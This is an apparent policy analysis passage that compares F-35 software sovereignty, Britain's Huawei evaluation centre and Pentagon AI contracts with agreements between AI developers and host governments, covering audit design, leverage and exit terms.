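Air forces had to deal with dependence on another country's software before health ministries did. Britain joined the American F-35 fighter programme as its most senior foreign partner and contributed about $2 billion to development. Much of what the aircraft can do depends on its software. British officials worried that without access to American technology they would have to ask Washington whenever they wanted to repair or upgrade the aircraft or fit a new weapon.

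In March 2006 the minister for defence procurement, Lord Drayson, told US senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology to operate it independently. That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft, and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. Britain signed up to the next stage of the programme in December.

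The promise did not include the source code. In November 2009 Reuters reported that an American programme official had said no partner, including Britain, would receive it. The US would instead maintain the software centrally. Britain shares a laboratory with allies at an air force base in Florida, where its staff prepare the data files its aircraft use to recognise enemy radars and other threats.

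Britain therefore secured a promise about what it could do with the aircraft instead of the code it had demanded. Such a promise is often the better thing to ask for, since millions of lines of code are of little use to a customer who cannot safely change them. However, British staff do an important part of the work in the United States, and Britain still depends on American updates and a shared supply of spare parts. In March 2025, when some Europeans worried that the US could disable their aircraft remotely, the programme's office denied that a "kill switch" existed. The denial may well be true, but a supplier can also ground a fleet slowly by withholding parts.

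Britain also had unusual leverage. It had put money in early, its companies make parts for every F-35, and the US wanted its closest ally in the programme. A host state that buys ChatGPT accounts has none of these advantages. It might gain some leverage if its companies or laboratories supplied something the developer could not easily replace.

### The Huawei centre

In November 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, under arrangements with the British government, so that experts could check the equipment it was selling to British phone and broadband companies. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2019. Several safeguards made this a better basis for an audit than it looks.

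All permanent staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the work programme. From 2014, a senior GCHQ official who later became head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

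The government also paid for an annual check on the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes how the accountants Ernst & Young looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing and reporting during 2019 and had no major concerns. But Huawei was late with 5 of the 30 pieces of hardware and 3 of the 27 pieces of software that the centre requested. Huawei also saw three reports on minor issues before the government or the phone companies did.

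The centre usually reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to threaten national security, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected itself, as happened in 2019. Testers of AI models normally tell the developer first. A host government whose hospitals are at risk would do better to ask for the arrangement used with Huawei.

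### Was the centre reading the right code?

British security officials and Huawei both approved the centre's building to hold all of Huawei's source code. That is far deeper access than any government is known to have to a frontier developer's systems. Phone masts, however, run binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had given the centre one version of the code and built its products from another, the review would have been worthless.

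The centre tried to rule this out by building products itself from the code it had reviewed and comparing the results with what Huawei shipped. The two had to be equivalent, though harmless details could differ. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains why this was so hard. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier projects. Some of its tools were long out of date and could produce different binaries from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes had different contents. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

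Huawei started with four products and achieved a repeatable build of one, but no British phone company could use that version. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, though each match was a special project rather than a result of Huawei's normal process. There were also too many versions to check. Four phone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse different code for each company.

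A host that audits an AI model would similarly need to check that the model it tested is the one that answers the nurses. This is partly easier than it was for Huawei, because a model's weights are a file, and two copies of a file can be compared by computing a short digital fingerprint of each. But unless the host could inspect the developer's servers, it would still have to trust the developer's account of which file they had loaded. The developer can also change the model's answers without touching the weights, by changing the instructions and filters around the model.

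### What the oversight board concluded

In 2018 the board downgraded its assessment, saying it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. It repeated this in 2019 and 2020. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. In 2019 it found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei's repair introduced another major flaw, and the NCSC told the company to rewrite the code completely.

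Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The board welcomed the money but said in 2019 and 2020 that it had not seen a convincing plan. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) later reported progress on matching code and on fixing specific faults, but no overall improvement in quality during 2020. A voluntary audit can evidently get individual faults repaired, but changing how a company works is harder, especially when the auditors' country accounts for a small part of its business.

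Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to these reports, which were unanimous in 2019 and 2020. Their agreement makes the criticism more credible, and the company's seats on the board probably didn't soften it much.

The two sides still read the findings differently. The 2019 report did not establish that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors, meaning secret ways in for a spy, though Huawei (2019) said the report confirmed this. The centre could not yet show that the code it had read was the code in use, so it could not rule out a backdoor. The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it had found.

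### Why the audit did not settle the decision

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. In May the US tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer rely on chips made with American technology. In July Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

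The oversight board took no part in either decision and had no power over what phone companies bought. Its job was to judge the centre and the equipment. Ministers also had to decide how far to depend on a company subject to Chinese law and how much weight to give a dispute with Washington, questions that code review could not answer.

The audit was of some use. The NCSC said it changed its advice because it could not be confident in products redesigned around unfamiliar chips, and ten years of reviewing Huawei's engineering gave it grounds for that view. The centre's findings also helped phone companies manage the old equipment while they replaced it.

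American sanctions hampered the audit, although the US had no part in it. The US put the centre on the same trade blacklist as Huawei because it belonged to the company's British subsidiary, and this delayed some of the centre's testing equipment. The US government's request in September 2026 that AI developers withhold models from the UK's AI Security Institute would have had a similar effect.

A host government might struggle to copy the centre for OpenAI or Anthropic, although the design is sound: the supplier pays, the government vets the staff and chairs the board, and outsiders check the centre's independence. Huawei agreed to it because many British officials distrusted the company and it wanted to stay in the market. American developers face no comparable pressure in most host countries. The work is also demanding. The centre needed nearly 40 specialists to complete 42 product evaluations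 in 2019, all for one company.

### What happened when suppliers tried to limit the Pentagon

Arms-exporting states routinely limit how buyers may use a weapon. In 2026, AI companies tried to set similar limits for the US Department of War, with mixed results.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and related papers, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, and all four contracts provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. No published agreement with a host state describes such close cooperation, although the Pentagon contracts were also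 secret until the lawsuit.

During contract talks in early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which it considered current models too unreliable to control. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. The same day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

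The last threat was the most dangerous. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, point out that $200 million was small for a company whose annual revenue was running at $14 billion in February. But Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power, are also military contractors. If Hegseth's order had stood as he announced it, Anthropic could have lost that computing power.

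The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation and the order to contractors, ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and the law on how agencies make decisions. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. The Pentagon may therefore remove Anthropic's products from its own systems, but it cannot stop its contractors from dealing with the company elsewhere. Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled by May, and Claude briefly became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

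OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than that list. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the ban on letting them control autonomous weapons by themselves applies only where the law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

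OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But in the published clauses, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that clearly fixes which version applies. OpenAI's practical safeguards are more convincing. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the filters around them, and its security-cleared engineers work with the users. This lets the company check some of what the Pentagon does. It can also terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it, though it would be doing so against a customer that had just tried to isolate one of its competitors.

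On 2 March the two sides added a clause against deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The clause does not mention anyone else, so a host state whose citizens' data passes through American systems would have to negotiate its own protection.

An ordinary host government could do much less than the Pentagon if a developer refused its terms. Australia could cancel a contract, and it could ban the product from government devices, as it did with DeepSeek, but it could not threaten the developer's computing supply. Developers can therefore impose conditions on most foreign governments at little risk. Some of those conditions may be good, such as a refusal to help police track journalists, but the company chooses them.

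### The agreements compared

| Arrangement | Who inspects whom | Legal force | Jurisdiction | Training | Exit | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US arms sale | The supplier state inspects the buyer | Agreement between states, backed by US law | US law decides whether the buyer stays eligible | Sold with the weapons or given as aid | The US can stop deliveries; the buyer keeps what it has | Little |
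| NATO status-of-forces agreement | No routine inspection; both sides must share evidence | Treaty | Divided by type of offence | None | One year's notice | Full: any member can be host or sender |
| US access to Philippine bases since 2014 | The host may enter the sites | Binding agreement between governments | Divided under the 1998 agreement | Joint exercises | One year's notice after ten years | Limited |
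| Britain and the F-35 | The US keeps the source code; Britain prepares its own threat data | Joint statement and a memorandum between governments | Mainly US export law | Part of the programme | Possible, but Britain would have to replace the aircraft | Some: British firms make parts |
| Huawei centre | The host oversees checks on the supplier | Arrangements with the company; no dedicated statute | British law; US sanctions also affected it | None for the host's users | Britain allowed seven years to remove 5G equipment | None |
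| Pentagon and OpenAI | The supplier monitors use through its own safeguards | Contract | US law | OpenAI's engineers work with users | OpenAI may terminate for breach | Information flows both ways |
| Typical MOU between a developer and a host | Neither has a right to inspect | Usually none | Host law applies, but the home state can block supply | Promised in general terms | Either side can stop at any time | Little |

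### Where the comparison fails

A weapon or a base is a physical thing in a known place. When the Americans left Subic Bay, the Philippines kept the harbour and the runway and turned the site into a commercial port. A health ministry that loses access to a closed model keeps its files and its staff's habits, but has no model to run. Inspection also differs, because officials cannot inspect a model hosted abroad by visiting a local site.

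AI models also change more often than most defence equipment. An air force decides when to install new software on its aircraft, but an AI developer can replace a model for every user overnight, without the customer doing anything. Huawei's frequent patches had already made it hard for the Banbury centre to keep up, even though phone companies had to update those products themselves.

The greatest difference is how quickly an arrangement can end. The US took 14 months to leave the Philippines after the Senate's vote, and Britain gave its phone companies more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. F-35s would keep flying for a while if the US stopped sending parts. By contrast, Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 within hours of receiving the government's letter. Long notice periods are common in defence agreements, even though the host could often cope without them for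 a time, but rare in AI agreements, where a host would need them immediately.

Finally, AI developers, unlike allies, have not promised to help defend the governments they supply. If the US grounded Britain's F-35s, it would weaken a country that it is bound by treaty to help defend and whose aircraft it might need. That gives Britain some protection beyond its contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI owe a foreign ministry only what its contract and the law require, and they have to obey their own government first.

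A host could try to close that gap by asking the US to cover AI models in an existing defence agreement. This might work for a cyber-defence agency that needs a restricted model. In return, the US would probably require American inspections and limits on sharing, and the agreement would be unlikely to cover nurses' case notes. For that sort of work, a ministry that deals with a company can sue it or replace it with a competitor, which defence ministries can seldom do with their suppliers.
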